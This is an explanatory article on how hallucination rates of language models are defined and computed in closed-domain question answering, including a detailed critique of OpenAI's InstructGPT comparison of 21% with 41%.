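# Measuring hallucination and truthfulness in language models on closed-domain question answering

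## Closed-domain question answering and how a hallucination rate is defined

In closed-domain question answering, a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of writing to predict what text comes next) answers a question using only a text supplied with it. The text may be a paragraph, a contract, a statute or a few passages from a search engine. A closed-domain hallucination is a statement in the answer that the supplied text contradicts or does not support. The hallucination rate is the share of a model's answers that contain a hallucination, or the share of individual claims in those answers that are hallucinations.

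Closed-domain question answering matters wherever answers should come from a document rather than the model's memory. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports that administrative staff regularly name hallucination as one of the main barriers to using language models at work. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) measures hallucination in eight systems that answer questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. Developers also cite hallucination rates as evidence that a training method works. The best-known case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training its GPT-3 model further on human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT has a hallucination rate of 21% on closed-domain tasks, compared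 with 41% for GPT-3.

To interpret a hallucination rate such as 21%, a reader needs to know what the raters counted as a hallucination and what total they divided that count by. Researchers have defined both in several ways.

### The task and its neighbours

Here is a passage written for the purpose:

> The Forth Bridge is a steel railway bridge across the Firth of Forth, west of Edinburgh. It opened in March 1890.

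"When did the Forth Bridge open?" is an answerable question because the passage contains the date. "Who designed the Forth Bridge?" is unanswerable because the passage does not mention the designers. A model may well have learned in training that John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it, but the right response is still an abstention, which is a reply that declines to answer, for instance because the source text lacks the information.

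Dalerci and colleagues tested models on three sets of German questions, giving a context with each question. The first set has 4,710 questions on short Wikipedia extracts, which average about 214 words. The second has 72 questions on public-administration documents. The third has 129 legal questions, for which the model receives the full text of a law, over 5,500 words on average. The prompt for the Wikipedia questions tells the model to reply "No answer" if the answer does not follow from the context. The prompt for the administrative documents has a similar instruction, but the prompt for the legal questions does not. These instructions affect the result because a model that is told how to decline is less likely to guess.

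Closed-book question answering is nearly the opposite task, because the model gets only the question and must answer from memory. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models this way, without context or tools. Open-domain question answering allows any subject and supplies no particular text, so a system may answer from memory or first search a large collection. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches and then passes what it found to the model. If the model must keep to the retrieved passages, its answering step is closed-domain question answering, with those passages as the source text.

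"Closed domain" can also mean restricted to one subject area. A system that takes only medical questions, or only questions about one company's products, is closed-domain in this sense even if it answers everything from memory. Dalerci and colleagues also use "domain" to mean a subject area in *MÖVE*, where they discuss benchmarks of "domain competence" in law, history or the natural sciences.

OpenAI's usage in 2022 was broader in a different way. It called a task closed-domain if the output should contain no information absent from the input, which includes summarization as well as question answering. OpenAI's contractors also sorted customers' prompts by use, with separate categories for "Closed QA" (2.6% of the prompts in one of the training sets) and "Open QA" (12.4%). The 21% and 41% refer to closed-domain tasks in general, not just to "Closed QA".

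### Faithfulness and factual correctness

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, describe how the meaning of "hallucination" has changed from content unfaithful to a source, in early work on language generation, to content that is often defined as false in the world, in work on large language models. Some researchers also use the word for breaches of instructions or logic. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in their titles from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work.

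For closed-domain answering the distinction that matters most is between faithfulness, which is support by the source text, and factual correctness, which is truth in the world. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, state it formally. Let *a* be an answer, which one can think of as a set of claims *c*, and let *R* be the reference against which a rater checks it. Write R ⊨ c if the reference provides sufficient evidence for the claim, R ⊭ c if it does not, and R ⊨ ¬c if it contradicts the claim. Each criterion is then a function that takes the value 1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 for a sound one:

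- y_faith(a, R) = 1 if *a* contains at least one claim with R ⊭ c.
- y_fact(a, R) = 1 if *a* contains at least one claim with R ⊨ ¬c, or at least one specific factual claim (a date, a name, a number) that is untrue.

The gap between the two arises because R ⊭ c is a weaker condition than R ⊨ ¬c. A text can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. Valjakka and colleagues wrote the definitions for open-domain tests, in which *R* is a short list of accepted answers, and used them to compare automatic labels with human ones. The definitions also apply to closed-domain answering if *R* is the source text.

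Four possible replies to the question about the opening of the Forth Bridge show where the criteria agree.

| Reply | Relation to the passage | y_faith | y_fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in March 1890. | The passage supports it | 0 | 0 |
| It opened in March 1909. | The passage contradicts it | 1 | 1 |
| It opened in March 1890, and Queen Victoria performed the ceremony. | Addition, false | 1 | 1 |
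| It opened in March 1890, and the Prince of Wales performed the ceremony. | Addition, true | 1 | 0 |

The two functions disagree only on the last reply. The Prince of Wales did open the bridge, so a rater who checks the reply against the facts passes it, while a rater who checks it against the passage marks it as hallucinated. Both functions apply to the whole answer, so an answer with a correct date still fails if another detail is false. Some raters are more lenient. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), a set of 827 Arabic questions, classes an answer that addresses the main question but adds an invented fact as a "partial" hallucination, and records it as a separate category of non-hallucinated answer.

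The second function counts any contradiction of the reference as a hallucination, even when the reference is wrong. Suppose the passage had given the date as 1895. A model that replied "1890" would be correct about the world, but both functions would still mark the reply as a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics in Cape Town. If a model is asked what the document says and answers "Paris", it has hallucinated by that paper's definition, even though it has stated a fact. Similarly, in an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the context dates the founding of Google to 2001 and the model replies 1998. Marking such replies as hallucinations is natural in closed-domain work, since the question was about the text. But when the source contains an error, the formula above and a strict test of factual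 correctness ("are the claims true?") give different results.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

An older pair of terms classifies hallucinations differently. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents information in the document, while an *extrinsic* hallucination adds information that a reader could not infer from it. In the table, the reply with the wrong year is intrinsic and both replies about the ceremony are extrinsic.

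An intrinsic hallucination does not have to contradict the source. Maynez and colleagues discuss a summary that calls a politician a former candidate for mayor of London. The article is about his candidacy but does not confirm that he had been a candidate before. They count the phrase as intrinsic because it recombines material from the article into a claim the article does not support.

Maynez and colleagues also named the *factual hallucination*, a correct addition that is not in the document. Their example is a summary that gives 2016 as the year of an election that the article doesn't date. They argued that such additions are acceptable if they improve the summary, as when a sports report draws on the writer's knowledge of the game. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise says they could lead to better summaries.

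The case against tolerating true additions is stronger in question answering over a supplied text. A person who asks what a contract provides and receives a true statement about contracts in general has not had the question answered. The reader also cannot tell true additions from false ones without consulting other sources, which defeats the purpose of supplying the text. In Maynez and colleagues' human evaluation of summaries of 500 articles, more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. Those summaries came from systems of 2020 and earlier, and for models that have absorbed more knowledge of the world, a larger share of the additions will presumably be true. Judgments of faithfulness and factuality will then differ more often, so the choice between the two criteria matters more as models improve.

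"Intrinsic" and "extrinsic" now have a second meaning. In *HalluLens* (2025), Bang and colleagues keep "intrinsic" for output inconsistent with the input but define "extrinsic" as output inconsistent with the model's *training data*. *The Map of Misbelief* uses similar definitions. Under the 2020 definition, the Prince of Wales is an extrinsic addition because the passage does not mention him. Under the *HalluLens* definitions, the reply is intrinsic because that category includes anything the input does not support, and it would not count as extrinsic if the training data contain the fact. Readers therefore cannot assume that an "extrinsic hallucination rate" in a recent paper comes from comparing the answers with a source text.

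### Truthfulness and honesty

Truthfulness is about whether a model's statements about the world are true, while honesty is about whether the model states what it believes. A speaker can sincerely say something false, or accidentally say something true while trying to deceive.

OpenAI's researchers wanted InstructGPT to be honest, but they thought they could not measure honesty. They would have had to compare the model's output with its "belief" about the correct output, and they could not read beliefs off a large neural network. They measured truthfulness instead, using the closed-domain hallucination rate and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions and come without a source text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that these measures capture only a small part of what people mean by truthfulness.

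The concession is fair, because under OpenAI's own definition the first measure tests faithfulness to the input. It penalizes a model for a true statement that is missing from the input, but not for a false one copied correctly from a mistaken document. A model can therefore score better by staying closer to the input, even if it has learned no new facts.

"Truthfulness" is also the name of some specific scores. *CRAG* (2024), a benchmark for RAG systems, gives 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one, 0 for a missing one and −1 for an incorrect one, and defines truthfulness as the average over all questions. A system that declines every question scores 0, which is higher than the score of any system that is wrong more often than right. The score is useful for ranking systems, but it does not measure the share of statements that are true.

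### Four ways to compute the rate

The hallucination rate depends on the denominator even when raters agree on every label. Suppose a model is tested on 100 questions about supplied passages, 80 answerable and 20 not, and responds as follows.

| | Correct answer | Unsupported answer | Abstention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions | 72 | 6 | 2 | 80 |
| Unanswerable questions | none possible | 12 | 8 | 20 |
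| All questions | 72 | 18 | 10 | 100 |

The model attempted 90 questions and produced 18 hallucinated answers. Suppose also that the 90 answers contain 360 separate claims, 24 of which the passages don't support.

| Rate | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per question asked | hallucinated answers ÷ all questions | 18 ÷ 100 = 18% |
| Per answer attempted | hallucinated answers ÷ (all questions − abstentions) | 18 ÷ 90 = 20% |
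| Per claim | unsupported claims ÷ all claims | 24 ÷ 360 = 6.7% |
| Among responses that are not correct | hallucinated answers ÷ (hallucinated answers + mistaken abstentions) | 18 ÷ 20 = 90% |

One model, with one set of labels, thus has a hallucination rate of 6.7%, 18%, 20% or 90%.

The simplest hallucination rate is calculated **per question asked**, as the share of all responses that are hallucinated. Alansari and Luqman use it in *HalluScore*, where human annotators label the responses. An appendix to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives a formula for it. If every attempted answer is either correct or hallucinated, the rate equals the answer rate (the share of questions attempted) minus the accuracy (the share answered correctly), here 90% − 72% = 18%. A model can therefore lower its rate by declining to answer more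 often, even if its knowledge hasn't improved.

A hallucination rate can be defined per attempted answer, which leaves refusals out of the denominator. Bang and colleagues define it this way for the short factual questions in *HalluLens* and report the refusal rate alongside it. *KGHaluBench* (2026) uses the same denominator for one of its two rates. This kind of rate shows how far a user can trust an answer the model gives, but it does not show how often the model answers. In the *HalluLens* results for two 2024 models, GPT-4o declined 4% of the questions and was wrong on 45% of those it attempted. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, was wrong on 48% of its attempts but declined 83% of the questions. As a share of all questions, GPT-4o was wrong on about 43% and right on 53%, while Llama-3.1-8B was wrong on about 8% and right on 9%. These questions came without a source text, but the arithmetic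 is the same with one.

To compute a hallucination rate per claim, a rater or a program splits the answer into single factual statements and checks each against the text. "It opened in March 1890, and the Prince of Wales performed the ceremony" yields two claims, one of which the passage supports. Dalerci and colleagues measure the proportion of an answer's claims that the context supports, which is one minus the hallucination rate for that answer. Das and colleagues report both per-claim and per-answer rates, counting an answer as hallucinated if it contains at least one hallucinated claim.

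The hallucination rate per answer can be much higher than the rate per claim. If each claim independently had a 5% chance of being unsupported, an answer of ten claims would contain at least one unsupported claim about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Das and colleagues found a similar gap. One of their systems, which combined the search method E5 with OpenAI's GPT-5, hallucinated in 5.6% of its claims about the General Data Protection Regulation and in 36.2% of its answers, at 9.5 claims per answer. The two rates can also rank systems in opposite orders. On the same questions, a system built on GPT-4 and the keyword search method BM25 had a lower rate of hallucinated claims than one built on the open model Mixtral and E5 (2.9% against 4.7%), but a higher rate of answers containing a hallucination (30.9% against 21.5%). The GPT-4 system's answers were more than twice as long (13.5 claims against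 6), so each had more claims that could be hallucinated.

Counting claims raises two further complications: how to average them and how finely to divide an answer. A researcher can divide the number of hallucinated claims by the total across all answers, or compute a rate for each answer and take the mean, which gives a short answer as much weight as a long one. Das and colleagues define their rate as a share of all claims, but their figures look like means over answers. Their distribution for E5 with GPT-5 adds up to 97 hallucinated claims in roughly 1,415, or 6.9%, while their main results give 5.6%. The rate also depends on how answers are divided. "It opened in March 1890" could be one claim or two, and splitting the supported material into more claims lowers the rate without changing the answer.

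Das and colleagues add a "strict" version of each rate that counts only contradicted claims. The ordinary rate counts both contradicted and unsupported claims, so the strict rate should never exceed it, but in several rows it does. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code, the strict rate is 6.1% of claims and the ordinary rate is 1.2%. The two sets of figures cannot describe the same labels, so subtracting one from the other would be unsafe.

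**Among responses that are not correct.** This rate measures how often a model answers instead of abstaining when it fails to give the correct response. In the worked example, 20 responses were not correct (18 hallucinated answers and 2 mistaken abstentions), so the rate is 18 ÷ 20, or 90%. The 8 abstentions on unanswerable questions were correct and are not counted. *MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a test of medical assistants that must draw on records of earlier conversations, defines hallucination this way, as the proportion of incorrect responses that are confident wrong answers and not abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson and colleagues) uses a similar rate but includes partly correct answers and every abstention in the denominator, which would give 18 ÷ 28, or 64%, for the same example.

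Such a rate measures a model's tendency to give a wrong answer rather than decline, and it is a poor measure of how often users see false statements. A model that never declines scores 100% even if it gets only one question in a thousand wrong. The *MedMemoryBench* results contain a milder case. A memory system called Letta had a higher hallucination rate than plain keyword retrieval (80% versus 72%), but it also answered more questions correctly in the simpler of the two test settings (51% versus 35%). If both sets of figures cover the same questions, Letta gave confident wrong answers to about 39% of all questions and keyword retrieval to about 47%.

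All four rates depend on which questions are in the test. In the worked example, the model hallucinated on 12 of 20 unanswerable questions (60%) and on 6 of 80 answerable ones (7.5%). Its rate per question would have been 7.5% if the test had no unanswerable questions and about 34% if half were unanswerable. Test builders also often choose questions for their difficulty. At one stage of building *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman tried 1,153 questions on 17 models, discarded those on which two or fewer models hallucinated, and kept 327. A rate from such a set is useful for comparing models, but it is a poor forecast of the rate in ordinary use.

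### Comparing two rates

A drop in hallucination rate is commonly described either as an absolute reduction, which is the difference in percentage points, or as a relative reduction, which is that difference divided by the starting rate. GPT-3's rate was 41% and InstructGPT's was 21%, an absolute reduction of 20 points and a relative reduction of 20 ÷ 41, or 49%. The relative reduction is the basis for OpenAI's phrase "about half as often".

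A fall from 4% to 2% is also a relative reduction of about half, but it spares a user 2 bad answers in 100 rather than 20. Relative figures also depend on whether one reports the share of outputs with hallucinations or the share without. By the second measure, the same InstructGPT result is a rise from 59% to 79%, a relative gain of 34%. The choice of denominator matters too. In the *HalluLens* data, Llama-3.1-8B's hallucination rate is 81% lower than GPT-4o's per question asked but 7% higher per answer attempted.

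Any rate from a finite test also carries sampling error. If a test has *n* independent questions, and *p* is the share of hallucinated answers, the standard error of that share is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

The formula follows from treating each label as a draw that comes out 1 with probability *p*. A single draw has variance p(1 − p), and averaging *n* draws divides the variance by *n*. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the formula to HumanEval, a test of 164 items, and gets a standard error of 4 percentage points at 50% accuracy. For the 18% of 100 questions above, the standard error is 3.8 points, and the usual 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) is about 10% to 26%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. The rate among responses that are not correct has the largest error because its denominator is small. When that rate is 18 out of 20, the standard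 error is 6.7 points and the interval extends past 100%, a sign that the approximation no longer holds.

For two rates from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. If the first model hallucinated on 18% of 100 questions and a second on 10% of another 100, the difference of 8 points would have a standard error of 4.9 points, so chance could explain it. When both models answer the *same* questions, a paired comparison is more precise because the questions on which both hallucinate no longer add noise. Suppose both models hallucinated on 8 questions, only the first on another 10, and only the second on another 2. The rates are still 18% and 10%, but the standard error of the difference falls to 3.4 points, less than half the 8-point difference.

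The formula assumes that labels are independent, which is often untrue in closed-domain tests because several questions may share one passage and several claims share one answer. A model that misreads a passage will tend to get all of them wrong. For the 24 unsupported claims out of 360, the formula gives a standard error of 1.3 points. If each answer contained four claims that were always either all supported or all unsupported, the true standard error would be 2.6 points, the same as for 90 independent observations. Clustered standard errors correct for this dependence. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, cites work by Miller from 2024 in which clustered errors were more than three times as large as the naive ones.

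Adding more questions reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct for raters' mistakes. If raters miss one in five hallucinated answers and never flag a sound one, a true rate of 20% will appear as 16% no matter how many questions the test has.

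## Human ratings: the InstructGPT comparison of 21% with 41%

Paid contractors read the models' answers and recorded whether each one contained a hallucination. They found hallucinations in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of plain GPT-3's. OpenAI announced the InstructGPT models in January 2022 in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the experiment in full. The lowest rate OpenAI published, 7.8%, was for a version of GPT-3 trained only on example answers, without reinforcement learning.

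### How OpenAI trained the models

GPT-3 is a base model, which means it is trained only to predict text. OpenAI used three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, supplied the human feedback. The prompts came from the contractors and from customers trying an earlier InstructGPT model on OpenAI's website.

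The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on them for 16 passes through the data to produce the "SFT model" in the comparison.

The second step produced a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Each pair of answers in a ranking has a preferred member, y_w, and a rejected one, y_l. For a prompt x, the reward model r learns to minimize the average over all pairs of

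−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. This quantity is small when the preferred answer scores much higher than the rejected one.

The third step was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for which OpenAI used an algorithm called PPO. The model wrote answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and the algorithm adjusted the model to maximize

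E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ].

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the answer y, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability under the supervised model this step started from. The β term penalizes the model for drifting from that starting point, and the γ term rewards it for continuing to predict ordinary text z of the kind GPT-3 first learned from. OpenAI trained one set of models with γ = 0, called PPO, and another with γ = 27.8, called PPO-ptx. In the paper, "InstructGPT" means PPO-ptx unless otherwise specified.

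Neither formula contains a term for hallucination. An invented detail could lower an answer's reward only if contractors tended to notice such details and rank answers lower for them.

### What the raters labelled

OpenAI evaluated the models on prompts from customers whose data it had not used for training. A contractor gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and then answered yes/no questions about it, such as whether it attempted the right task, contained violent content or contained a hallucination. For closed-domain tasks, OpenAI reported the share of answers marked as containing a hallucination.

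The excerpt of the contractors' instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* does not define the hallucination label separately. The closest item is in the description of a truthful answer, which includes, on tasks like summarization, "not making up details that are not part of the input description". The description of a helpful answer also includes not assuming context that the user did not give, "besides things like facts about the world". For example, in a reply to an email, the model should not write that the sender is free next weekend if nobody has told it so.

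These instructions leave it unclear whether contractors should tick the box for a true addition, such as the Prince of Wales in the Forth Bridge example. OpenAI's definition of a closed-domain task rules out such additions, but a contractor could reasonably decide that a true fact is not "made up" and leave the box unticked. The published rates may therefore measure something between strict faithfulness and factual correctness.

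OpenAI chose its contractors mainly for their ability to recognize and respond to sensitive content, and also for how well their rankings agreed with the researchers'. It did not select them for skill at checking an answer against a document.

### The published rates

OpenAI compared five set-ups: GPT-3, GPT-3 with a "few-shot" prompt, and the three kinds of trained model. A few-shot prompt puts a prefix of worked examples before the user's request to show the model what to do. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and the team kept the one whose answers the reward model scored highest.

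The paper's text gives hallucination rates only for GPT-3 and InstructGPT. A bar chart in the paper shows the other set-ups, without printed values. The results table in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* adds a rate for the SFT model.

| Set-up | Further training | Announcement | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 41.4% | 41% |
| GPT-3 with few-shot prompt | None | Not included | Chart only |
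| SFT | Example answers | 7.8% | Chart only |
| PPO | RLHF, γ = 0 | Not included | Chart only |
| InstructGPT (PPO-ptx in the paper) | RLHF, γ = 27.8 | 17.2% | 21% |

Both documents describe the rates as averages over the three model sizes, so the 21% figure does not show how often the largest model hallucinated. Rates of 30%, 20% and 13% for the three sizes would average 21%, as would three rates of 21%.

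InstructGPT's rate is 17.2% in the announcement and 21% in the paper, and neither explains the difference. A change in the test prompts or in the averaging is an unlikely cause, because GPT-3's rate is the same in both. The announcement's figures for toxic language are evidence against another possible cause, that the announcement used the PPO models and the paper used PPO-ptx. Those figures are 0.233 for GPT-3, 0.199 for SFT and 0.196 for InstructGPT, which match the paper's results for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, SFT and PPO-ptx models when told to be respectful. The PPO model of that size scored 0.205. The matches also show that at least one row of the announcement's table is not an average over sizes, despite the note below it.

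InstructGPT's hallucination rate was 20 to 24 percentage points below GPT-3's, depending on which InstructGPT figure is used, while the SFT model's was 34 points below. The comparison therefore does not support the idea that RLHF caused the reduction. Training on example answers alone produced a larger reduction, and the models that also went through RLHF hallucinated at least twice as often as the SFT model.

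Contractors nevertheless preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest SFT model about 73% of the time across all kinds of prompts. InstructGPT also did better than the SFT model on TruthfulQA.

### Why the SFT model may have hallucinated less

Answer length is the simplest possible explanation for the gap, because an answer with more claims is more likely to contain at least one hallucination. The example answers that contractors wrote for their own prompts were short, with a median of 18 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the SFT model learned to imitate them. Suppose every claim had a 4% chance of being unsupported, whichever model made it. Then 7.8% of answers with two claims would contain a hallucination (1 − 0.96²), compared with 21.7% of answers with six claims. A threefold difference in length could therefore explain the whole gap, even if the models kept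 to the text equally well.

In a separate test of toxic language, the SFT model was the least toxic, and its text continued the prompt least plausibly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* suggests that the model might have been producing "very short or degenerate responses" in that test. The paper does not report how long the answers to closed-domain prompts were or adjust the hallucination rates for length.

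The contractors' priorities are another possible explanation. When they produced the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Contractors might therefore have ranked fuller answers with unsupported details highly during training, which would have taught the reward model to favour such answers, and then marked similar answers as hallucinations in the evaluation. Helpfulness also came first when contractors wrote the example answers, but a person summarizing a passage has little reason to invent anything to be helpful. OpenAI did not test this explanation, which would have required collecting new rankings with truthfulness first and training again.

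The SFT training set also had a larger share of closed-domain tasks, which require working from a supplied text. They made up 27.4% of its contractor-annotated prompts, compared with 19.4% of those in the reward model's training set.

The SFT model in the comparison is also not the model that RLHF started from. OpenAI trained the SFT model for 16 passes through the example answers, but trained the starting model for RLHF for only two passes and mixed in 10% general text. This lighter training may have left the RLHF models closer to GPT-3 in behavior before any reinforcement learning. A clean test of RLHF would compare the same model's hallucination rate before and after that step.

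PPO-ptx models have a further link to GPT-3 because the γ term keeps rewarding them for predicting ordinary text. OpenAI's researchers warned that this could bring back undesirable behaviour present in such text. Their chart allows a relevant comparison because it has bars for both PPO and PPO-ptx, but they did not discuss the difference. They also did not test the other explanations.

### How many answers the rates rest on

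The paper does not give the number of closed-domain answers that contractors labelled, but its appendix allows an estimate. The test set had 3,196 prompts, and contractors marked 11.8% of the annotated test prompts as closed-domain. If that share held for the whole set, there were about 377 closed-domain prompts. The standard-error formula then gives these approximate 95% margins, treating each rate as coming from 377 independent answers:

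| Model | Hallucination rate | Estimated margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41% | ±5.0 points |
| InstructGPT | 21% | ±4.1 points |
| SFT | 7.8% | ±2.7 points |

The actual margins of error could be smaller if contractors labelled answers from all three model sizes to every prompt. Each rate would then be based on about 1,130 labels, although three answers to the same prompt are not independent. If contractors labelled only some of the prompts, the margins would be wider. Customers contributed fewer than two test prompts each on average, so multiple prompts from the same person should not have distorted the result much.

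The main differences are unlikely to be due to chance. If GPT-3 and InstructGPT are treated as separate samples, they differ by 20 points, with an estimated margin of error of 6.4. Even using the lower figure for InstructGPT, the gap between it and the SFT model is 9.4 points, with a margin of 4.7. The 4-point discrepancy between the announcement and the paper could be sampling error if the two figures came from separate rounds of labelling.

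Question answering is only a small part of the sample. If "Closed QA" had the same 2.6% share in the test set as in the training data, it would supply about 83 prompts. With 83 answers, the interval around a rate of 21% would run from about 12% to 30%. Not all of these prompts would have had a source text, because one of OpenAI's examples of "Closed QA" is a multiple-choice question about the shape of the Earth.

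OpenAI did not publish a separate rate for question answering, and the combined rate is consistent with a wide range of possible values. If "Closed QA" made up 22% of the closed-domain prompts (2.6 ÷ 11.8), InstructGPT could have averaged about 21% by hallucinating on 5% of those and 26% of the rest, or on 50% of those and 13% of the rest.

### Scores on reading tests

The paper reports separate results for three public question-answering tests that supply a passage. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions whose answers are not in the passage, and OpenAI prompted the models to reply "Not in background" to those. QuAC consists of conversations about a paragraph, and its prompt gave a similar instruction. DROP requires some reasoning over the passage, such as finding the second-largest of several percentages.

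The score on each is F1, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and a reference answer. It is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first without worked examples in the prompt and then with them:

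| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT (PPO-ptx) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 64.3 / 69.8 | 57.7 / 65.9 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
| QuAC | 42.6 / 45.4 | 45.2 / 48.8 | 34.5 / 36.0 | 41.6 / 47.0 |
| DROP | 27.5 / 35.3 | 15.8 / 35.9 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |

Without worked examples, InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on all three tests, and with them it was roughly level on SQuAD 2.0, slightly ahead on QuAC and slightly behind on DROP. The PPO model did worse than GPT-3 in every comparison. OpenAI added the γ term to reduce such drops in scores on public tests.

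The scores do not contradict the human ratings, because F1 does not measure hallucination. A correct answer in a full sentence loses points for its extra words, while a wrong date can earn some for naming the right month. The SFT model had by far the lowest published hallucination rate, yet it scored below GPT-3 on SQuAD 2.0. Still, these tests show no general improvement in answering questions about a passage, which a reader might have expected from "half as many hallucinations".

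### How reliable the labels are

When choosing the better of two answers, contractors who had worked on the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group, who had not worked on it, agreed 77.3% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so the contractors often disagreed. OpenAI did not report how often they agreed on whether an answer contained a hallucination. That judgment might be easier because contractors can check the answer against a text, but it also takes more patience. To limit costs, OpenAI had only one contractor label most of the comparisons.

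Mistakes by raters do not necessarily exaggerate a difference between models. Let s be the raters' sensitivity (the share of real hallucinations they catch) and t their specificity (the share of sound answers they pass). If the true hallucination rate is p, the rate they record is

s·p + (1 − t)(1 − p).

If two models have true rates p₁ and p₂, the recorded difference is (s + t − 1)(p₁ − p₂), where s is the sensitivity and t the specificity. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the recorded difference is 0.75 times the true one, so a recorded difference of 20 points would correspond to a true difference of about 27.

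This reasoning requires raters to be equally accurate on every model, which is doubtful. Raters can spot an off-topic answer more easily than one wrong detail in a fluent paragraph. If such details made up a larger share of InstructGPT's errors than of GPT-3's, raters would have missed a larger share of InstructGPT's errors, making its advantage over GPT-3 look too large. Longer answers also take more checking, so raters may have missed more errors by InstructGPT than by the SFT model. In that case, the true gap between those two models would be larger than the published one.

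OpenAI also used the same team of contractors for its training data and its main evaluations, so the people judging InstructGPT were among those whose preferences it was trained on. The second group of contractors served as a check on this. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, but OpenAI did not report separate hallucination rates from their ratings.

### GPT-3 as a baseline

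The drop from 41% to 21% is less impressive if the test prompts disadvantaged GPT-3, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that they probably did. The prompts came from people using an earlier InstructGPT model, who could just write an instruction, whereas GPT-3 works best when the prompt looks like the beginning of a document that the answer would naturally continue.

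One of the paper's examples shows how this can affect a closed-domain task. The prompt supplies a news passage about unemployment during the coronavirus pandemic and asks for two bullet points, one on a positive trend and one on a negative trend. The largest GPT-3 model continued the article instead, adding employment statistics and a quotation from an economist that are not in the passage. The largest InstructGPT model wrote two bullet points, but the first suggested that recent job gains had been greater than in earlier months, whereas according to the passage the pace of gains had slowed.

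The contractor's example answer also contains a mistake. It gives the rise in unemployment claims as 860,000 to 870,000, but the earlier figure in the passage is 866,000. A strict rater would mark all three answers as hallucinated, but GPT-3's failure differs because it did not attempt the task. Some of the drop from 41% to 21% may therefore have occurred because InstructGPT is better at identifying what the user is asking for, not because it is more faithful to the text. OpenAI asked raters whether each answer attempted the right task, but it did not publish a hallucination rate for only the answers that did.

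The few-shot prompt was a partial remedy, since worked examples make GPT-3 more likely to carry out an instruction. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but to GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt only 71% of the time. Comparing the hallucination rates of InstructGPT and few-shot GPT-3 would measure the effect of the training more fairly than comparing 21% with 41%, but the paper shows that comparison only as bars in a chart.

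OpenAI also repeated part of the evaluation on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The preference results did not change significantly, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse. This makes the choice of prompts less likely to explain why raters generally preferred InstructGPT. OpenAI did not report hallucination rates for the GPT-3 prompts, so the 20-point drop could still depend on the choice of prompts.

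### The models that customers used

The models in the experiment were not identical to those OpenAI offered to customers. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI described the public versions as updates, trained on the same human feedback by a "similar but slightly different" method. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, later pointed out that, by OpenAI's own description, the public model text-davinci-002 was trained with a supervised method called FeedME, and only its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF using PPO. Because the SFT and RLHF models had very different results in the experiment, the 21% cannot be taken as the hallucination rate of either public model, and even less as that of models with newer training.

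## Training experiments: what instruction tuning does to the use of a supplied text

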